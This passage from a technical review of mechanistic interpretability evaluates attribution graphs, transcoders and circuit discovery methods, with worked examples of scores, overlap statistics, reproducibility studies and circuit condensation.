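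If feature A received all its input from the error node, no path would connect the input to the output, and the replacement score would fall to 0. The graph completeness score would still be (0 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 2.4 = 0.58, because the graph would explain most of the input to B and to the output. The replacement score is therefore more useful to someone who wants to trace an answer back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit to a graph that explains only the later steps.

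### Why short paths score better

The two formulas imply a simple relation between the scores:

1 − replacement score = L · (1 − graph completeness score)

L is the average number of steps from the output back to an input or error node, if each step follows an edge with probability equal to that edge's share of the node's input. In the invented graph, L is 2.4, and 2.4 · (1 − 0.708) = 0.70. Each step can land on an error node, so a graph with longer paths has a lower replacement score even if its nodes are equally well explained.

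This helps interpret the values Ameisen and colleagues report for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Both transcoders have 10 million features.

| Transcoder | Graph completeness | Replacement | L, from the relation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | about 2.0 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | about 2.9 |

Individual nodes are explained almost equally well in the two graphs. If the per-layer graph had the cross-layer graph's shorter paths, its replacement score would rise from 0.37 to about 0.57, close to the cross-layer graph's 0.61, so path length accounts for most of the difference between the two scores.

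Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they may leave out steps the model takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merges into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Part of the cross-layer graph's higher replacement score would then come from leaving out these steps.

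Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) offer preliminary evidence of this risk in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron in the original model.

### How pruning changes the scores

Pruning lowers both scores because the removed nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds:

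| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Keeping 80% of the influence gives a completeness score of 0.70 here, so the pruning threshold and the score are different quantities. Raising the threshold to 95% increases the score by 0.17 but makes the graph more than four times as large. Readers need to know whether a published score is for the graph before or after pruning.

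The score can also depend on how a program turns pruned nodes into errors. Lindsey and colleagues add the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and position, and take absolute values afterwards, so opposite contributions can cancel. For example, suppose a node has a remaining input of 6 and pruned inputs of 3 and −3 from the same layer and position. If the program counts the pruned inputs separately, half of the node's input comes from errors, but if it adds them together first, none does. This example doesn't show how often cancellation matters in real graphs.

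Researchers can get a small graph by pruning a larger one or by training a transcoder with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that combining them worked best. They recommend training a transcoder with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph to that size.

A graph's score doesn't apply to the simplified diagram drawn from it. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately left their diagrams unscored because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as ones that detect a maths problem.

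### Checking the copy against the original

A graph with no error nodes could still describe the wrong mechanism, because a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared their graphs with the results of interventions on the original model. Besides the effect on the output, described earlier, they measured how much ablating each feature changed the activations of later features on 20 prompts. The influences in the graphs and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, which suggests that a strong connection in a graph usually corresponds to a real effect.

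They also made the same change to the original model and to the corrected copy, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 (0 is perfect). The differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this check despite having better replacement and completeness scores, so choosing a transcoder by its graph scores alone could favour one whose corrected copy predicts interventions less well.

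The targeted experiments in the case studies gave mostly encouraging results, but some of those results were almost guaranteed. If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A nearly always changes B as predicted, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the edge. The more informative result is whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the answer. The researchers also chose the range of layers with the largest effect on the answer, and they often had to reverse a feature's activation to get a clear result. In the "DAG" example, reversing the activation of the "say _A" feature group had only a minor effect, and the answer changed noticeably when they multiplied the activation by −5.

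Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with the original MLPs by measuring how each responds to small changes in its input. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, their responses had a similarity of only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Features that closely resembled a single neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The measure doesn't cover large interventions, but the result suggests that many features help reconstruct the MLP's output without matching how the MLP computes it.

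### Why the graph doesn't explain attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the more interesting step, in which the model attends to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt".

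Likewise, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended traces the answer "B" to features at option B but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Separate experiments found three features that are active on correct options and play a crucial role. The researchers say their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

Neither graph score detects this problem. An edge that passes through frozen attention counts as explained if it starts at a feature or an input token, so a graph that leads straight from "Sally" to "Sally" could score close to 1. The intervention checks don't detect it either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed in the original model.

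Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their suppression is part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress features for declining to answer. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the features for declining are inactive and have no nodes in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

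### The effect of the number of active features

Zhuo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which features are active in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer, or 360 per token. Cross-Layer TopK, their own method, keeps the 360 strongest across the whole model, so it can use more features in layers that are hard to reconstruct. Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one limit across all tokens in a training batch and uses fixed thresholds after training. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, with a training penalty that reduces the number of active features.

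They scored graphs for the same 100 prompts with each transcoder. The unexplained variance measures reconstruction error on separate validation text.

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
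| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

The fairest comparison is between the two methods with 360 active features. Cross-Layer TopK's replacement score is 0.04 higher, and its completeness score is 0.008 higher. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether a difference as small as 0.008 would persist on other prompts.

JumpReLU ranks second on both scores despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its 452 active features, which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. They had aimed for 360, but training stalled above that. Their explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a JumpReLU transcoder with 360 active features. The number of features can't be the only factor, because Cross-Layer BatchTopK matched Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with 71 fewer active features.

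Better reconstruction doesn't always improve the graph either. Lindsey and colleagues tested transcoders with a skip connection, which adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its output. These had lower reconstruction error than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active features, but generally had worse replacement scores in GPT-2 small. The skip connection also passes on errors from earlier layers, which don't count toward the replacement score.

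### Graphs that use neurons as features

The number of active features matters most when comparing transcoders with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from MLP neurons. A graph that keeps every neuron reproduces the MLPs exactly and needs no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1.0 by construction. But it would be far too large to read, since Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons in each of its 34 layers. Transcoders can't improve on a score of 1.0, but they may reach a useful score with fewer active features.

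Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder and neuron graphs with equal numbers of active features on 30 prompts. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active features, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection had higher replacement scores than the most active neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Whether transcoders beat neurons therefore depends on both the type of transcoder and the number of active features, so a replacement score published without that number can't show which is better.

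Even at a matched number, a higher replacement score doesn't mean that the copy behaves more like the model when it runs without corrections. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a small linear correction for each layer. This brought the output probabilities closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed individual MLP outputs less accurately. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a transcoder for GPT-2, the KL divergence from the original model improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

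### Testing the features by ablation

A graph score can't replace a faithfulness test, because calculating it doesn't involve removing anything and rerunning the model. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) ran such a test on the name task with cross-layer transcoders. For each prompt, they kept only the features with the highest attribution scores, counting a feature separately at each token position. With their best selection method, 50 features gave an average faithfulness of 0.30 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.34 in Gemma 2 2B. With 200 features, the averages rose to 0.43 and 0.55. The standard deviation for Gemma was 0.46, so the average is a poor estimate for any single prompt.

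Chen and colleagues ran their test in the copy, so the missing behaviour could come from the features they removed or from the transcoder's errors. A test in the original model would subtract the contributions of the features outside the circuit from the real MLP outputs. As with autoencoder circuits, the researcher must then decide whether to ablate the error terms. Running the test both ways shows how much the result depends on the error terms.

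In this test, subtracting a cross-layer feature's contribution at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice, because later MLPs may also react to the earlier subtractions. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance and holding them fixed over a chosen range of layers. The range must end before the last layer; otherwise the experiment would fix every MLP output and leave no response to measure.

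## Comparing a circuit with known circuits, repeated runs and chance

A faithfulness of 0.43 for a 200-feature circuit could be good or bad, depending on what other circuits of that size achieve. Researchers can compare a circuit with a known correct circuit, with circuits from other runs, or with random circuits. All of these comparisons need a chance level, because large circuits, even ones with random edges, overlap with each other and contain most of the parts anyone might look for.

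### Models with a known circuit

Nobody knows every part that GPT-2 small uses for any task, so researchers also test their methods on models whose circuits they designed. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights. It produced the model in the earlier example that outputs the fraction of characters that are "x". Each step of the program has a known location in such a model, but the weights differ greatly from those that ordinary training produces.

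InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that are closer to ordinary models because they are trained. InterpBench assigns each step of a program to a node, then trains the model to give the right answers and to respond to swapped activations as the program would. For example, if a node is meant to hold a running count, replacing its value with the one from another prompt must change the output to match the other count. The training also penalises any effect on the output from nodes outside the circuit. MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, includes one of these models, which does the name task.

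### Counting right and wrong edges

Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, of which 20 form the true circuit. A method finds 16 edges, and 14 of them are right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, the share of found edges that are right | 14 / 16 | 0.875 |
| Recall, the share of true edges that the method found | 14 / 20 | 0.70 |
| Wrong edges, extra plus missed | 2 + 6 | 8 |

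Papers call the number of wrong edges the structural Hamming distance. When the true circuit is a small part of the graph, this measure can score an empty circuit better than one that contains the whole mechanism. Here, an empty circuit would have 20 wrong edges, while a circuit with all 20 true edges and 25 others would have 25.

For its trained model, MIB scores a ranking of edges by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge, so random rankings average 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When true edges are rare, the score can be high even if the top-ranked edges are wrong. If 49 of the 980 other edges ranked above all 20 true ones, the area would still be 1 − 49/980 = 0.95, but a circuit made from the top 49 edges would contain no true edges.

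*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* tests CircuitLasso, a method that needs no ablation, by counting wrong edges. CircuitLasso records activations on many inputs, then predicts each node's activation from those of earlier nodes with a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients are the edges. The test covered 16 synthetic InterpBench models and one for the name task.

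| Method | Average wrong edges | Average time | Missed edges as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds | 72% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds | 75% |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds | 81% |

CircuitLasso had the same number of wrong edges as integrated gradients on 11 of the 16 synthetic models and differed by at most one on the other five. It took a third of the time. A nonlinear version had slightly fewer wrong edges, 2.84 on average, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

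All three methods missed true edges far more often than they added false ones. CircuitLasso averaged 1.90 missed edges and 0.44 extra ones. These add up to 2.34, less than its overall average of 3.16, so the breakdown probably leaves out the name task. If so, that task accounts for about 16 of CircuitLasso's roughly 54 wrong edges, and the most realistic task was also by far the hardest.

A looser cutoff would recover some missed edges but also include more false ones. At the cutoffs in this test, missing edges are a greater concern than false ones.

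### What a built-in circuit may leave out

InterpBench's training discourages the backups that make real circuits hard to find. Because nodes outside the circuit are trained not to affect the output, no spare head can take over when another fails, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a method that always drops one of two redundant heads. InterpBench also gives each step its own node, whereas a head in a language model may take part in many tasks. Even the true circuit of a compiled model can depend on the ablation, as the earlier example of an edge that carries only token positions showed.

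Some evidence suggests that these models are easier. Under all three kinds of ablation that Geng and colleagues tried, faithfulness misranked circuits less often in InterpBench models than in pretrained ones. Outside the benchmark, CircuitLasso also wrongly linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self" when its developers applied it to autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. They call this a spurious correlation, which probably arose because the two kinds of words often occur in the same sentences.

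A method that does badly on a built-in circuit has a real fault, because the network does contain the right answer, but doing well on one doesn't rule out failure on a language model.

### Published circuits as the right answer

For ordinary models, the closest thing to a known answer is a circuit that other researchers worked out by hand. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges from GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven tasks not used in training. Earlier papers identify the important components for six of these tasks. The new circuits contained all of those components for four tasks, 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement and 7 of 8 for acronyms.

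Random circuits would also find nearly all of the named heads, if a head counts as found when the circuit contains any of its edges. A head in GPT-2 small has between 412 and 434 incoming and outgoing edges, or about 1.3% of the total. The smallest of the seven circuits has 480 edges, and a random set of that size would include at least one edge of any given head with a probability of about 99.8%. Random sets as large as the bigger circuits would miss even fewer heads.

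Khadka's other checks are more informative. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 on every task, while the circuits the program found scored between about 0.83 and 1.00. Recovering the named connections between heads would also be a much harder test than recovering the heads, because a particular connection would rarely appear by chance.

### Overlap and its chance level

Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits:

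J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two circuits have 200 edges each and share 100, their union has 300 edges and J is 0.33, although each contains half of the other's edges.

To find the chance level, suppose both circuits contain k edges drawn at random from a graph with |E| edges. They share k²/|E| edges on average, and dividing by the expected union gives approximately

J by chance = k / (2|E| − k)

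In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, two random circuits of 200 edges have an expected overlap of 200 / 64,782 = 0.0031. For two random circuits of 10,000 edges, the expected overlap is 0.18. It also depends on whether circuits are measured in edges or heads. Two random sets of 26 of the model's 144 heads overlap by about 0.10. An overlap of 0.10 is therefore no better than chance for those sets of heads, but over 30 times chance for the 200-edge circuits.

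The maximum Jaccard similarity also depends on the circuits' relative sizes. If a circuit with 10 edges lies entirely inside one with 10,000, their similarity is only 0.001. A low value can mean that the circuits have mostly different edges, or only that one is much bigger. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger one would distinguish these cases.

### One task under 15,840 settings

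In August 2026, Mahale published a test of how much a circuit depends on reasonable choices by the researcher. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. A circuit could form part of that documentation, but it would be of little use if two competent analysts with the same model and software filed contradictory descriptions.

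The study used the name task in GPT-2 small and varied seven things: the objective for scoring edges, the ablation, the source of the counterfactual prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings.

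A threshold rule then chose a circuit of between 10 and 10,000 edges for each combination. In 8,279 cases (52.3%), no size met the rule, which left 7,561 usable circuits. The rule rejected 63–78% of the combinations that used three of the four metrics, but only 0.3% of those that used the fourth, comprehensiveness, which normally measures the damage from removing a circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the usable circuits instead of the planned 25%.

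The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale describes the circuits as almost disjoint, but the published sizes suggest that the low overlap partly reflects differences in size. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4% even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one. The mean overlap was 14%, about 45 times the chance level used in the paper, which is for two 200-edge circuits. Averaging the chance level over every combination of sizes in the pool gives about 2.3%, so the observed mean is closer to six times chance.

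To see whether the differences would matter to a reader, fixed computer code turned each circuit into a short statement about where it mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). If n_c circuits yield statement c and there are N circuits in all, the share of pairs with different statements is

F = 1 − [ sum over c of n_c(n_c − 1) ] / [ N(N − 1) ]

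If six of ten circuits are described as early and four as late, F is 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53. For the 7,561 circuits, F was 0.732. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", described 41.1% of the circuits, and the next, "late layers, sparse", described 28.5%. Mahale proposes that, even under the most lenient standard considered, a statement is fit for filing only if at least 80% of reasonable settings lead to it.

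Agreeing on any one setting in advance would not have eliminated the disagreement. Holding the evaluation metric constant helped most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Holding the random sample of prompts constant made almost no difference.

### How size changes the result

Much of the disagreement is about size. The disagreement falls from 73.2% to 57.3% when size is dropped from the statement, and to 27.1% when the comparison is also limited to circuits with the same number of edges.

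Circuit size depended most on the combination of ablation and source of counterfactual prompts. The interaction between these two choices, meaning their combined effect beyond what each does separately, explained 78.8% of the variation in size on a logarithmic scale. The ablation alone explained 4.4%, the threshold 4.1% and the evaluation metric 0.7%. The threshold's small share reflects a grid with only three threshold values, but the results still show that two papers with the same threshold can report very different sizes.

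Size even reversed the comparison with random circuits. Over the whole pool, statements differed for 67.7% of pairs of random circuits, against 73.2% for the circuits that the methods found, so the random circuits looked more consistent. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the figures were 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for the others. (This last figure is slightly above 27.1% because it keeps size in the statement.) The breakdown by size explains the reversal:

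| Edges | Usable circuits | Different statements, found circuits | Different statements, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random set of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, so every such set leads to the same statement. Large random circuits therefore agree with each other, and there were enough of them to lower the overall figure.

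The same effect makes the 27.1% rate of disagreement among found circuits misleadingly low. About 40% of the same-size pairs are between circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all gave the same statement. Without those two sizes, the rate would be about 45%. Most of the remaining pairs are between circuits of only 10 edges, and circuits that small may not do the task at all.

Mahale also checked whether the circuits behave alike. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt came out right or wrong 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

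κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the chance level. Here it was 0.015, so the circuits made almost unrelated mistakes. But accuracy ranged from 51% for some circuit sizes to 95% for others, and 51% is hardly better than picking one of the two names at random. Two circuits with random outputs would have a kappa near 0 whatever mechanism they came from.

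The study has one author and covers one model and one task, and more than half of its settings produced no circuit. It leaves out options that the software lacks, such as optimal ablation. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The effect of mixing circuits of different sizes follows from arithmetic, however, so it would arise anywhere.

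### Different edges that do the same work

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, from June 2026, concludes more reassuringly that the copying circuits described earlier share a mechanism, even though they also look different. The researchers ran the search three times for each model under five conditions: four ranges of token frequency and a mix of all four. Unlike a random comparison, the repeated runs show how much overlap to expect when only the sample changes. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different frequency ranges had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for two runs on new samples from the same range, so the low overlap is not in itself evidence of separate mechanisms.

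The researchers then tested what the differing edges do. They started with a core of edges that appeared under all five conditions, added the edges found for only one frequency range, and measured accuracy on every range. In Pythia-1.4b, the additional edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own range and by 73 on the other ranges. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

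The core alone recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. Edges that appeared under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can discard most of a working circuit, because each run may include a different one of several interchangeable edges.

Circuits described as "interchangeable" can still perform worse when one replaces another. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92.1% on more common tokens, but circuits found on common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. The evidence that the circuits share a mechanism is stronger than the evidence that each circuit is adequate on its own.

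To test whether the method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers with two of them. After one cue, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt, and after another it had to recall one from a memorised table. Ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and ablating MLPs damaged recall but not copying. In the six models that passed this check, circuits for the two cues had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 between repeated runs for one cue, and edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when the separation is this clean, though mechanisms in a pretrained model may be more entangled.

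### Keeping the selected edges or everything their sources send

These results depend on testing exactly the edges in the circuit. Many papers use a more lenient test, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls source-level evaluation. If at least one of a node's outgoing edges is in the circuit, this test leaves all of them intact. Edge-level evaluation leaves only the circuit's edges intact and gives every other edge its counterfactual value.

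Edge-level and source-level tests can differ greatly. In GPT-2 small, a source-level test keeps all 409 outgoing edges of a first-layer head even if the circuit includes only one of them. In Pythia-1.4b, the core of edges common to all five conditions had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level. The gap was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 0.22.

Source-level scores also can't show whether two circuits with different edges do the same work. Two circuits that share no edges run as the same circuit if their edges start from the same nodes, so they must get the same score. A paper that lists edges needs an edge-level score to support the list. A source-level score would be fair for a circuit presented only as a set of nodes, provided everything the test leaves running counts toward the circuit's size.

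### Where the two studies conflict

Both studies find that circuits for a single task can share few edges. They differ on whether such circuits are different explanations or different samples of one explanation. Mahale argues that a kappa of 0.015 rules out the circuits being interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that its circuits agree on 78–93% of prompts in the four larger models, and that pairs from the same frequency range agree no more often than pairs from different ranges.

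The studies conflict partly because they measure agreement differently. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% even if their mistakes were unrelated, so raw agreement of 78–93% doesn't show that they fail on the same prompts. A low kappa shows that their mistakes differ, but not that they get their right answers in different ways.

The studies also differ in what they vary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changes the prompts and keeps the ablation, the metric and each model's threshold the same. Nearly all its circuits retain at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale changes the measurement and includes circuits that barely do the task. The results are compatible where both studies change the prompts, since new samples of prompts hardly changed the statements in Mahale's study either.

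Even the contradiction between "early layers" and "late layers" may be less serious than it sounds. The name task needs early heads that detect the repeated name and late heads that produce the answer. One circuit could include more of the early edges and another more of the late ones, and both could be incomplete descriptions of the same route through the model. Still, a regulator who received only the two statements would be misled.

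Researchers could settle much of this by taking circuits from Mahale's grid that have the same number of edges and retain, say, 80% of the model's accuracy, and testing them all on new prompts with the same ablation. For two circuits, A and B, they could then add the edges found only in A to the edges the two share, separately do the same with the edges found only in B, and compare the answers prompt by prompt, especially where the full model is wrong. If both additions restored the same answers, the circuits would probably be samples of one mechanism. To find out whether the model contains two independent routes, researchers would also have to ablate each circuit in the full model, separately and then together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that its experiments leave this last question open.

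### Many perfect explanations of one small network

A more basic problem is that the usual criteria may not single out one explanation, even if every researcher uses the same settings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check every possibility. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or, then ran every possible circuit as a network of its own.

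They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test data. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. This produced 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each could be running. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons always had the same effect on the output. Even so, they found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

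As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had only one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four functions, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts don't mean that GPT-2 small has millions of equally good circuits for the name task. Exclusive or has only four input combinations, so a circuit can pass by getting four cases right, whereas a language task can have thousands of varied prompts. The search also didn't require circuits to be minimal or complete, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with unnecessary parts added, and a complement score might eliminate more. But Méloux and colleagues fairly point out that anyone who expects the problem to vanish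 in larger models needs to show why it would. They also note that uniqueness matters less for predicting or controlling a model, because several explanations can be equally useful for that.

### Controls in recent tools

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, software that can run several of these comparisons automatically. To measure stability, it repeats the search on different random samples of the data and reports both the Jaccard similarity of the circuits and the rank correlation of their scores. The correlation needs no cutoff, so circuit size can't distort it.

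CircuitKIT also compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size, using

z = (circuit's score − average random score) / standard deviation of the random scores

A large z is easy to get because random circuits usually lack an essential edge and score near zero. If they average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.30 has a z of 30 despite failing to reproduce most of the behaviour. All 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored higher than 100 random circuits of equal size, but many mediocre circuits would also pass this test.

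Baselines of the same size that are harder to beat are more useful. Seth and colleagues include circuits made from the parts with the largest weights. Khadka compares each circuit found by a new method with a baseline made from the same number of top-ranked edges from integrated gradients, which researchers could have built without the new method. The new circuits were at least as faithful as the baselines on nine of ten tasks. Between 30% and 50% of their edges ranked too low to be in the baseline, and deleting those edges reduced faithfulness on nine tasks, so the new method identified useful edges that the ranking missed.

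*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and Khadka test necessity by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Accuracy fell almost to zero in the first paper's copying experiments, and faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 in Khadka's. This confirms that the model can't do the task without the circuit, but a much larger circuit or one with a single indispensable edge would also pass the test. Ablating random circuits of the same size, as Shi and colleagues did, shows how much of the damage is due to the choice of edges.

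Repeated runs take more compute than the other controls. The 75 copying circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten hours each. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Gradient methods need less compute, so researchers who use them can do many more runs.

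## What a small circuit does and does not show

Every check on a circuit takes less work when the circuit is small, and some checks are possible only then. A circuit with 13 edges has 78 pairs of edges and 8,192 subsets, so a researcher can ablate all of them. A circuit with 400 edges has 79,800 pairs and 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, and no one could test that many subsets.

Small circuits are easier to read. A person can follow nine connections on one page and work out what should happen when one is missing. Researchers therefore have good reason to want small circuits, and some now train models to make them easier to find.

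### Retraining a model to shrink its circuits

Most search methods leave the model unchanged. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains it slightly so that one behaviour fits into fewer edges. The method repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by integrated gradients.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%, which then carry counterfactual values.
3. Train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model, until the circuit's output probabilities are close to the original model's.
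4. Keep the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of prediction error on other text, rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

The adapter learns from the original model's probabilities because training on the right answers could teach it a new way to do the task through the remaining edges.

The experiments covered four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the average reduction in size for each task, compared with circuits that integrated gradients found in the unmodified models. It also gives the number of edges in three of the models.

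| Task | Average reduction | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.7 times | 58 | 12 | 169 |
| Induction | 18.2 times | 160 | 3 | 404 |
| Agreement | 5.1 times | 453 | 125 | 1,054 |
| Documentation | 2.7 times | 144 | 3 | 1,877 |

The condensed circuits were 8.1 times smaller on average across all tasks, and smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of task and model. Without training, the same search gave circuits 7.4 times larger than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction comes from changing the weights.

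Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, and Senthil Kumar tested all 5,952 of their subsets. Eleven contained no smaller circuit that passed. Seven of the others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the remaining one had 12 edges when three would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues would call the eleven subset-minimal, though a smaller circuit made of different edges could still exist.

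When pairs of edges were ablated in 48 circuits, every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects. Even a circuit with three edges may therefore not consist of three independent contributions, and the edge count doesn't show whether it does.

### The original model or the retrained one

Senthil Kumar acknowledges that a condensed circuit describes the retrained model, but argues that it also closely matches the original. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts, with a median KL divergence of 0.215. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the divergence was 0.056, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model. In the median case, the circuit from the unmodified model contained 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for random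 edges.

The adapter was trained to reduce the divergence, so the low value is weaker evidence than it looks. The outputs match, but the computation behind them could have changed.

Predicting which prompts the original model will get wrong is a harder test. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the condensed circuits scored a median of 0.894, and unmodified circuits with the same number of edges scored 0.645. But the unmodified circuits reached 0.981 at full size. Condensation gives a better circuit for a given number of edges, but a researcher who can accept a larger circuit may learn more about the original model without retraining it.

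Retraining also raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by a median of 9% and by about 70% in the worst case. The 5% limit didn't prevent this because the search applied it to other text.

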